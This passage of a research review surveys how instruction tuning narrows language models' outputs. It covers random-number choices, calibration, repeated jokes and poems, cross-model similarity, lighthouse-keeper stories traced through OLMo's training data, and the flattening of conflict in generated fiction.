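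They took two of their four main prompts from Janus: the question about a random integer, and a chat in which a friendly AI assistant thinks of one. The other two imitated a Python session and a command-line session, each calling a real random number generator. Text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97, and across the four prompts the base model was not consistently more varied than the tuned ones. On a further prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy, although text-davinci-002 apparently didn't answer it with a number in the range.

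Commenters pointed out that the two tuned models descended from code-davinci-002, not from davinci. The team added the right base model and said its observations had not changed much, except that the base model no longer had by far the lowest entropy on any prompt.

The team also gave davinci the opening of the lawyer's greentext. Somebody left in six of the ten continuations, and three others got stuck repeating themselves. This weakens Janus's example, but the team sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more predictable.

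They knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more mode collapse than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If anything, they expected less, because RLHF includes a KL penalty and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't. But the penalty normally measures distance from the SFT model, so it can't restore variety that SFT has already removed. The team also argued that RLHF outputs were an unlikely source of text-davinci-002's habits, since text-davinci-003 didn't share them. But text-davinci-003 is newer, and its behavior is weak evidence about the older models whose outputs OpenAI used.

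One commenter objected that the measurements missed what users were complaining about, such as ChatGPT's insistence on rhyming poems. The entropy of the next token can be high while the text as a whole is predictable. In the wedding stories, the model might have had many options at every word and still have ended at a wedding party. The commenter proposed comparing whole texts with embeddings. A member of the team answered that they had tried this and given up because the embedding model put similar completions far apart.

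### GPT-4's lost calibration

Shortly after the team finished its post, OpenAI released evidence from a much stronger model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training on multiple-choice exam questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70 percent probability, for example, were right about 70 percent of the time. Post-training made the model significantly less well calibrated.

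Calibration and variety are different, but both depend on the probabilities a model gives to answers other than its most likely one. The Conjecture team added a note accepting OpenAI's result as a case of RLHF lowering entropy. But OpenAI's comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of the supervised stage.

A later paper, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), finds the same damage in other models. It compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percent on average but also raised calibration error by 13.1 percent, and putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 percent to the error.

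*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) evaluates the methods separately. Supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, made the model's confidence less reliable. This result is compatible with the evidence from text-davinci-002, which seems to point the other way, because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match the distribution of its examples. That distribution is a good guide to what is true when the examples are correct answers to exam questions, but a model that faithfully matches outputs that all earned top marks from raters can still produce a narrow range of outputs.

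Models may also become overconfident without training on human preferences. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for high scores rewards confident guesses.

### Random numbers in 2026

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, later made the number test much more precise by calculating the probability of every integer directly for 15 pairs of open models, each a base model and its tuned version. The paper measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. For numbers from 1 to 30, this distance rose after tuning in all 15 pairs. The largest change was in Google's gemma-3-4b, from 0.135 to 0.966, where the tuned model answered 17 almost every time. The top-p cutoff setting typically added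 only 0.035 to the distance.

Tuning produced different favorite numbers in different models. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs of base and tuned models and fell in five. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B preferred 17, with a probability of 18 percent, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99 percent. As with 42 and 97, simple sharpening of the base model's preferences can't explain this change.

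The tuned models did avoid some of the same numbers. They almost never chose the first or last number in the range, which base models also chose less often than others. Unlike base models, they also avoided multiples of 10.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked each commercial model they tested 200 times, at temperature 1, for a random integer from 1 to 100.

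| Model | Favorite | Share of answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

A fair generator would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 draws. GPT-5.4 comes closest by a wide margin, but it is still uneven. When asked to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same number 46 percent of the time, while GPT-4o did so in 94.3 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o chose 37 instead about half the time.

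The researchers also asked GPT-4o for uneven distributions, such as answering A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The percentages affected its answer, but it treated the more likely option as the correct one. With the 70/30 instruction, the log-probability of A was 14.75 nats higher than that of B, making A about 2.5 million times as probable. Restoring the 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Without the instruction about percentages, the gap was only 6.5 nats, so asking for a mixture concentrated the model's output further on a single answer.

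GPT-4o could nevertheless describe the distributions it failed to sample from. When Jang and colleagues asked for 20 draws in one reply, or for the probabilities themselves, the average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The lists of 20 weren't random, because the model wrote the values in nearly the same order every time. For a fair coin, it tended to alternate heads and tails. It could match the target proportions only when it had its earlier draws to work from, so it still failed when asked for a single draw.

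This matters for researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as various imaginary people, 50 times for each person. In 57 percent of cases, it gave the same answer for the same person every time. Asking the model directly how the public would answer reduced the average distance between its results and real survey results from 0.46 to 0.22.

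### How far tuning is responsible

Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three open models on five target distributions. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. On the 70/30 target, however, the tuned Llama came closer than its base version. Mistral's public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, so its result supports the lesson of Janus's correction that a model can lose range without RLHF. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, including the supervised one.

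Additional training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining on a huge amount of additional text, stayed about as close to the targets as the original base model. The researchers also gradually added the weight changes from tuning to two base models. The more of the change they added, the further the answers moved from the targets, and adding 25 percent more than the full change moved them further still.

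One likely reason for mode collapse is that training usually judges answers one at a time. A rater who sees the number 42 can't tell whether the model picked it at random or always says 42. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers instead, because rewarding answers individually makes it optimal to repeat the best one.

None of this explains why a particular model settles on a particular number. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found a single neuron in Qwen3-4B that strongly influences the choice. When they switched it off, the share of 17s among answers from 1 to 40 rose from 2 to 77 percent, but they could not say how training had produced the preference. Ansari suggests that the tuning data may carry human habits. In studies of people asked for a digit, 28 percent chose 7, and most tuned models also chose 7 most often when asked for a number from 1 to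 10. Ansari did not test the idea, saying that the models' tuning data are not public. But one of the models was OLMo 2, and Ai2 has released its data, so someone could check which random numbers appear in it.

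## The same jokes, metaphors and lighthouse keepers from different companies' models

Random numbers make a loss of variety easy to measure, but users more often want jokes, poems and stories. Researchers began counting repeats in this kind of writing soon after ChatGPT appeared. Later studies compared models from different companies and found that many of their repeats were the same.

### Twenty-five jokes

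For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke roughly 1,000 times in early 2023, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. They got 1,008 jokes, because one wording sometimes produced several at once. After they merged versions that differed only in phrasing, 25 jokes accounted for 917 of the 1,008.

The most common joke, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, appeared 140 times. Jokes about a tomato that saw the salad dressing, a math book with too many problems and scientists who don't trust atoms appeared about 120 times each. These four made up half of the total. If two users each asked for a joke, there was therefore about a 7 percent chance that both would get the same one of the top five. Among ten users, an average of three pairs would match.

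Jentzsch and Kersting had suspected that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a fixed list of jokes, but they dropped the idea because some jokes were so much more common than others. Still, all 25 were easy to find online with the same wording, so ChatGPT was mostly repeating existing jokes. Its attempts at variation could go wrong. In one, a man put his money in the blender because "he wanted to make time fly", a punchline that works when he blends his watch instead. ChatGPT did better when a request narrowed the subject. When asked for a joke about physics students, it wrote one about a student who left a lab partner because there was no chemistry.

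The counts can't show whether tuning was to blame, since Jentzsch and Kersting had no untuned version of ChatGPT to compare.

### Rhymes in the style of Whitman

Walt Whitman's poetry generally doesn't rhyme and has no regular four-line stanzas. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Bits of Grass*, asked text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 for poems in Whitman's style, and most of the results were in rhymed four-line stanzas. When the researchers pointed this out to ChatGPT or GPT-4 in conversation and asked for something else, the models usually wrote in the same form again. Even when the researchers put 17 of Whitman's own poems into GPT-4's prompt as examples, only about a quarter of its poems avoided the pattern.

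GPT-4 had clearly been trained on Whitman's work. When asked for the text of ten of his poems, it reproduced five almost perfectly. A weaker model could also learn his style through further training. Sawicki and colleagues trained classifiers to tell generated poems from real ones, and the classifiers did so every time for GPT-4's poems. Their accuracy fell to 61.5 percent for poems from a version of the older GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on Whitman's poems, where guessing would give 50 percent.

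Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, measured the habit on a larger scale. They collected 5,760 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering 24 forms and about 40 subjects, and compared them with some 3,700 poems from two American poetry websites. Four-line stanzas made up 17 percent of stanzas in the human poems, 67 percent in GPT-3.5's and 60 percent in GPT-4's. About 29 percent of the human lines rhymed, compared with 64 and 65 percent of the two models' lines. Three quarters of GPT-4's poems contained "echo" or "whisper".

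The models could follow a requested form, and GPT-4's sonnets nearly always had 14 lines. But they sometimes returned to their default style. When asked for a limerick of social commentary, GPT-4 wrote five rhymed four-line stanzas about smartphones. Some of the gap between the models' poems and the human ones may come from the choice of human poems, because the two websites that supplied them favor prestigious poets. Greeting-card verse would have been more similar to ChatGPT's poems.

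One early explanation for the rhymes is that raters favored rhymed poems and the reward model learned to do the same. Any English speaker can check whether a poem rhymes, while judging free verse takes practice, and many people don't like it anyway. Models may also stick to a small stock of rhymes for a technical reason. They read tokens, which carry little information about how words sound, so a reward model may recognize only rhymes that it has seen many times. Puns depend on sound too, so well-known ones are the safest. Because RLHF normally scores each answer separately, a model isn't penalized for telling every user the same scarecrow joke.

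This account fits what users saw, but it is based on reading many of ChatGPT's poems and includes no data on how raters judged them. Other companies' models seemed less affected at first. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, Claude 2 and 3, which Anthropic tuned with AI feedback, had a personality like ChatGPT's but less grating prose. A later Claude model still had the habit of writing about lighthouse keepers.

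### A hundred open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of models from different companies. They collected 26,070 requests from users' real conversations with GPT-4, choosing ones with many possible good answers, such as writing a motto or suggesting a business idea. They call this collection Infinity-Chat. They drew 100 test requests from it and asked people to check whether each was open-ended. For 89 percent of them, most checkers agreed that it was.

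Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and describe 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The team turned the answers into embeddings and calculated the similarity of each pair, on a scale where 1 means identical.

For 79 percent of model-request pairs, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to the same request from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. The average was 0.82 between DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's qwen-max and 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, although three separate companies developed these models.

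Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey", though that match is less surprising because both models come from the same company.

Requests with more possible answers got only slightly more varied answers. Jiang and colleagues separated out the requests that at least one checker thought had more than 20 reasonable answers. The average similarity was 0.80 for these and 0.84 for the rest.

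The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the answers from 25 models formed one big group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### Similar compared with what?

Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, so a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it sounds. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that almost any writer who stays on topic would exceed that range.

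They proposed a stricter comparison, using answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. In answers from 43 of the original models, such pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs were above 0.8, depending on how they separated the ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61 percent of all pairs were above 0.8, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models did repeat ideas, but much of the similarity came from answering the same question.

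Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the time metaphors by having a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 750 new answers from 15 models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a river appeared in 80.5 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent, with some answers offering several metaphors. In the original team's data, the river's share was 90.2 percent and weaving's was 3.3 percent. The second of the two clusters was therefore much smaller than the map suggested.

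Using time as the example also made repetition easier to find, because time produced some of the least varied metaphors among 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, travel and the internet.

Neither team has human answers to compare with the models' answers, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand people asked today might well do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they left out the results because they suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model, which would make people look as repetitive as chatbots.

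The teams also disagreed about remedies. Jiang and colleagues had tried min-p, a cutoff that adapts to how confident the model is, with a temperature of 2. The answers remained similar, so the team concluded that developers needed to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that nobody had shown that min-p increases variety, and that rewording the request did more. For example, telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48 to about 35 percent. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise, and Schaeffer's team didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

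Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. It now says that the unrelated pairs are not a matched baseline, and it presents changes to training as one part of a broader solution.

### When people like different answers equally

The same project collected data on human taste that may help explain the repetition. For each of 50 requests, people rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments of each answer and each pair, or 31,250 in total, whereas preference datasets usually contain only a few judgments of each answer.

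The raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better, so many answers ended up with similar average ratings. A reward model that reflected this would give those answers about the same score.

Jiang and colleagues tested six highly ranked reward models, along with language models acting as judges. The models' scores followed average human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed most. Tuning amplifies small differences in reward, so if people like two slogans equally but the reward model scores one higher, the tuned model may use that one almost every time.

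Some of the drop in agreement would occur even with a very good reward model. When all the answers in a group have nearly the same human rating, small random errors in the ratings can change their order, which lowers any correlation with that order. The study also didn't train a chat model on these rewards. It shows that reward models rank answers unreliably when many of them are good, which makes these models a plausible cause of narrowing.

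Jiang and colleagues do not determine why separate companies' models converge. They mention shared data and contamination by model-written text as possible causes, and they plan to test models without instruction tuning.

### The second street on the left

Embeddings measure similarity of wording and topic together, so they are imprecise for comparing stories. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) compares plots instead. Its first example is a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man lost on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away.

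Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a Kafka story, stopping just before a policeman answers a man who has asked for directions, and had it write 100 endings. None resembled Kafka's. In 50, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18, the second right. Sixteen mention a bakery as a landmark. Each ending would seem reasonable to a reader who hadn't seen the others.

To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues divided each story into short passages. They cut the story off after the first passage, after the second and so on, and had the model write 20 new continuations from each cut. GPT-4 then judged whether the events of a later passage also occurred in each continuation, ignoring details such as names. Let p_ij be the share of continuations from cut j that contain the events of passage i. The passage's score is

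$$\mathrm{SG}_i = -\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j \log p_{ij}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j}$$

with λ set to 0.9. The team calls it the Sui Generis score, and a high value means that the model rarely comes up with the same events. Early cuts carry more weight, because a plot turn that the model already produces from the opening lines is especially predictable.

A passage scores 3.0 if its events turn up in one of the 20 continuations from every cut, and 13.8 if they never turn up, which corresponds to treating "never" as one in a million. In one human story, everyone in an apartment building finds a note under the door that says "DUCK!" A passage in which the neighbors wonder why they should care scores 3.0. The ending, in which a woman comes out of a dark room holding a note that says "Goose", scores 13.8.

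Xu and colleagues applied the method to 50 story prompts from Reddit and 50 summaries of television episodes, using GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Stories by people scored much higher than stories by either model. The scores correlated moderately (0.55) with how surprising human readers found the passages.

This doesn't quite show that people's stories differ more from each other. The method compares every story with a model's continuations, so human stories would score well even if all people wrote the same one, as long as the model didn't. To avoid part of this problem, the team also compared LLaMA-3's stories with GPT-4's continuations instead of its own. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts, while the gap between LLaMA-3 and human writers was more than 6 points. GPT-4 therefore predicted LLaMA-3's plots almost as well as LLaMA-3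 did.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) provides the missing human baseline. D K and Hatzel took prompts and human stories from the same Reddit forum, added stories by ten models, and had both people and automatic methods judge how similar the narratives were. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Raising the temperature and telling the models what to avoid made no meaningful difference.

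There is some evidence from Chinese too. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), several models continued Chinese novels, and the plots were again very similar. Typically the hero sets out, defeats the enemy and triumphs. Many human adventure novels follow the same plot, so this is less striking than the directions to Kafka's station.

### Elias, Mara and the lighthouse

The clearest example of convergence comes from asking models to write a story. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five versions of "Write a story" that differed only in phrases like "please" and "tell me". They sent each version 1,000 times to each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ai2's OLMo 7B Thinking. The resulting 20,000 stories contain 12.8 million words. They chose small models to limit the cost, which came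 to $180, and report that larger models from the same families behave similarly.

A further model extracted the characters' first names, their professions and the settings. Hamilton and Mimno kept words that at least two of the four models used, then looked for the point at which the most common ones gave way to the rest. This left 11 words:

- the names Elias, Mara and Elara
- the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor
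- the setting lighthouse

At least one of these words appears in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Lighthouse" alone appears in 51.2 percent, "keeper" in 48.1 percent and "Elias" in 26.5 percent. In one of Gemini's stories, Elias has spent forty years tending a light that signals to the stars. Claude gave 56 percent of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The figure of 88.3 percent partly reflects how the researchers chose the words, since some words are more common than others in any large set of stories. But the difference from human writing is far too large for that to explain. Of 272,600 stories that people wrote for the Reddit forum, 235 mention a lighthouse, fewer than one in a thousand. Those writers were responding to specific prompts, some of which ruled out a lighthouse. People asked to "write a story" might mention one more often, but it's hard to imagine that half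 of them would.

Hamilton and Mimno see little difference between the models, but their counts show that the models clearly prefer different names. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
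| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

All four models often write about lighthouses, but they give the people who live there different names. Gemini tends to use Elias, GPT Mara and OLMo Elara. Claude rarely uses any of these names.

Chat models also reuse character names. *The Ghost Couple* (2026), a study of these default names, cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer 100 times and chose Marcus Chen every time. Claude also tends to pair an Elena with a Marcus, while GPT models favor Elara Voss and give her a different partner each time. The study also cites a finding that Elara Voss, a name with no known history before language models, is now attached to more than 60 books on Amazon. Books like these could end up in the training data of any company's later models.

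### Following the words through the training data

To check whether the four models could have learned these words from ordinary fiction, Hamilton and Mimno counted them in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021. "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in the novels and 2,428 times per million in the models' stories, about 900 times as often.

Next they turned to OLMo 3, whose training data is public. Its pretraining data contains about 3.9 billion documents, mostly by human writers. The researchers trained a classifier to separate fiction from other text, so that news reports and manuals wouldn't dilute the counts. They then did the same for the post-training data. These are again uses per million words:

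| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

These names and words are about as common in pretraining data as in published novels, so their frequency there can't by itself explain the models' habits. Post-training data comes closer to explaining them, at least for the names. "Elias" is about 20 times as common there as in the novels, but "lighthouse" is only about twice as common, which is too small a difference to explain most of the models' lighthouses.

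The post-training data contains 78,958 stories, and only 3,053 of them include any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno broke the stories down by training stage.

| Stage | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The share is more than twice as high in the preference data as in the SFT data, and higher still in the data for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that small datasets can have a disproportionate effect when combined with powerful tuning methods. This is plausible because preference tuning can make a slightly favored pattern dominant.

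This pattern is not proof, because the SFT stage could have taught the habit by itself. The SFT data has about 2,100 stories with these words, against 548 in the DPO data. The two datasets also contain different kinds of requests. Most of the SFT stories come from conversations with real users, who often wanted fan fiction about Japanese cartoons or video games. Those stories use existing characters, so they are less likely to include an Elias. When a user asks for a story without giving details, the model may draw mainly on the generic stories in its training data, where lighthouses are more common. If so, the overall figure of 3.9 percent understates how common they are in the examples the model draws on.

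Another problem with the DPO figure is that Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning answers, while DPO learns from the difference between winning and losing ones. If the losing stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs don't train the model to favor lighthouses. Many of the winning answers in OLMo 3's preference data also came from Qwen3 32B, so their vocabulary may reflect what that model tends to write. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own new answers, so a count of words in the dataset is even weaker evidence of what it learned.

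OLMo's data also can't show where the lighthouses in the other three models' stories came from. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models probably used preference data with these words, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish theirs. In UltraFeedback, one of the public preference datasets in the OLMo mix, a fairly high share of the stories (13.8 percent of 341) contain at least one of the words.

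Hamilton and Mimno suggest that tuning may favor stories about lighthouse keepers because they are safe. Much of the fiction in OLMo's post-training data involves copyrighted characters, crude humor or sexual content, and a model that learned to avoid all of these might settle on a lighthouse keeper. They leave this idea to future work. Raters' preferences for familiar text and for gentle, hopeful stories could also favor the lighthouse keeper.

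A more direct test would be to give "Write a story" to the OLMo checkpoint from each training stage and see when lighthouses start to appear. Researchers could also count lighthouses in the losing stories. To test the safety idea, they could remove the adult stories and fan fiction from the data, retrain the model and check whether it still writes about Elara living by the sea.

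## Happy endings and muted conflict: how tuning changes fiction

Readers complain about the plots of models' stories as well as the recurring names and settings. The plots tend to be upbeat and tidy, and the narrator often explains what everyone has learned. OpenAI's wedding-party model was an extreme case, but OpenAI had trained it with a reward for positive text. Researchers have also compared ordinary chat models' plots with those of human fiction, and one team has tracked the emotional tone of stories across OLMo's training stages.

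### Film plots that rarely end badly

In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's film plots with those of real films. They collected 819 plot summaries of recent films from Wikipedia, leaving out well-known films. For each film, they gave GPT-4 the genre, a reworded title and the opening situation, and asked it to write a plot summary. Trained annotators then classified 440 of the summaries by how the main character's fortunes change.

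| Main character's fortunes | Human plots | GPT-4's plots |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then fall again | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

In more than half of GPT-4's plots, the character gets into trouble and finds a way out, which is also the most common pattern in human films. GPT-4's plots reached the major setback and the climax earlier than human plots did. Their main characters' emotions were also more positive and less intense, and the gap widened in the second half.

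Tian and colleagues offer RLHF as "one possible explanation", but they didn't test a base model. The comparison also favors the films, because a screenwriter has months to work out an ending. A person who had to invent one on the spot might choose a happy one too.

### Stories that explain their own moral

The complaint about tidy plots still holds for models released in 2026. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 short stories from published books and used a model to work out a writing prompt for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt. Including the originals, there were 61,608 stories, averaging almost 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 questions about each story, and its answers mostly agreed with people's on a sample of 240.

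| Feature of the story | Human | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

Narrators explain the theme in about half of the human-written stories, so the models do more often what human authors already do. The models' endings are also tidier, but the table doesn't show that their stories are more cheerful, since a widow can accept her husband's death without becoming happy. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings, yet 88 percent of its stories had settings classed as bleak and oppressive, a higher share than for any other model or for the human authors.

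Other studies do find a positive slant. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that relationships between characters are markedly more positive in model-written stories than in human ones. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined stories that gpt-4o-mini wrote about many countries. The stories were full of nostalgia and shared much the same plot, in which the protagonist settles a conflict by organizing the community.

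Models also have trouble with villains. In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), their role-playing became less convincing as the characters became less moral, and they often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression. The paper hypothesizes that safety training interferes with these roles. If so, the niceness of model fiction comes partly from teaching models to avoid harm, and not only from raters' fondness for pleasant stories.

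### Endings that readers can see coming

A story with one plotline and a neat resolution is easy to predict. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured predictability by stopping at each sentence of a story and having the chat model Qwen3-32B write 100 possible endings. A smaller model then counted how many did not match the actual ending.

In the last fifth of *New Yorker* stories, 61 percent of predicted endings were still wrong, compared with 22 percent for stories by ten leading models. Stories from two amateur collections fell in between, at 31 and 38 percent.

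Part of this gap may exist because one chat model is good at guessing what another would write. Sui and colleagues checked the measure with five expert readers, whose ratings of tension agreed fairly well with it (a rank correlation of 0.66). But models wrote all six stories in that check, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between human and model fiction would be noticeable to readers.

The same team found that using a model as the judge can fail to detect the problem. On EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories on 22 criteria, none of which is tension. It gave GPT-5.2's stories 83.8 out of 100 and the *New Yorker* stories 78.6. If a judge like this replaced human raters in training, it would reward stories for being fluent and complete but not for keeping the reader guessing.

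### One opening, four versions of OLMo

None of these studies can show whether tuning caused the difference, because they compare finished chat models with people. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the stages of training directly. It used 3,023 stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 stories that people wrote from prompts in guided workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

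The team cut each story after 40, 60, 80 and 90 percent of its sentences. Four versions of OLMo 32B then each wrote five continuations from every cut, at a temperature of 1.2 and a top-p of 0.95. The versions were the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model and the final model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The author's own ending served as the human comparison.

To measure emotion, Li and colleagues had a classifier give every sentence one of 28 labels, which they grouped into families. "Conflict" here means that a sentence expresses anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust. A polite conversation between two people plotting against each other might not count. These are the shares of sentences for the *New Yorker* stories:

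| Emotion | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Fear and anxiety | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
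| Other | 7.3% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 8.0% | 7.5% |

The final model wrote well under half as much conflict as the authors, and far more neutral narration. When it continued the amateur stories, it also wrote about half as much conflict as the human writers, with 5.9 percent compared to 11.2 percent for the workshop stories and 5.2 percent compared to 9.9 percent for StoryStar. But neutral sentences rose only from 36.2 to 40.2 percent for the workshop stories and hardly at all for StoryStar. The drop in conflict was therefore more consistent across the stories than the rise in neutral narration.

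The classifier learned from labels assigned by GPT-5.5, and it matched them on only 66 percent of test sentences even when the team reduced the choice to four groups. Li and colleagues calculate that such errors would shrink the measured gap between human and model text by about half, assuming the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes on both.

### An odd base model

The base model's figure of 46.7 percent for conflict needs more caution. Li and colleagues suggest that the base model imitates the emotionally charged writing common in web text. If that were the whole explanation, the base model should also overdo conflict in the amateur stories, but its conflict shares there are 12.2 and 9.7 percent, close to the human ones.

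The base model's *New Yorker* continuations also have unusually long sentences, averaging about 41 words, compared with 16 for the human endings and 15 for the final model. A temperature of 1.2 can make a base model ramble, and a classifier that must assign one emotion to a long, rambling sentence may be unreliable. Comparing the final model with the human authors is therefore safer than comparing it with the base model.

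The prompt also changed between the base and SFT versions. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the others received a chat message asking them to continue it in the same tone and style. To measure the effect, the team gave the base model the same instruction as plain text. For the *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79.0 to 68.9 percent. The share was 36.5 percent for the SFT version and 20.7 percent for the final one. The instruction accounts for about a quarter of the drop between base and SFT. It accounts for none of the later drop, since all the tuned versions had the same kind of prompt.

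### Muted is different from cheerful

Suppose a story begins with two sisters dividing up their late mother's furniture. A writer might have them fight over a clock. A muted version would leave out the fight and have them pack the clock carefully and notice the afternoon light. A cheerful version would also leave out the fight, but it would add joy by having them hug and agree to share the clock.

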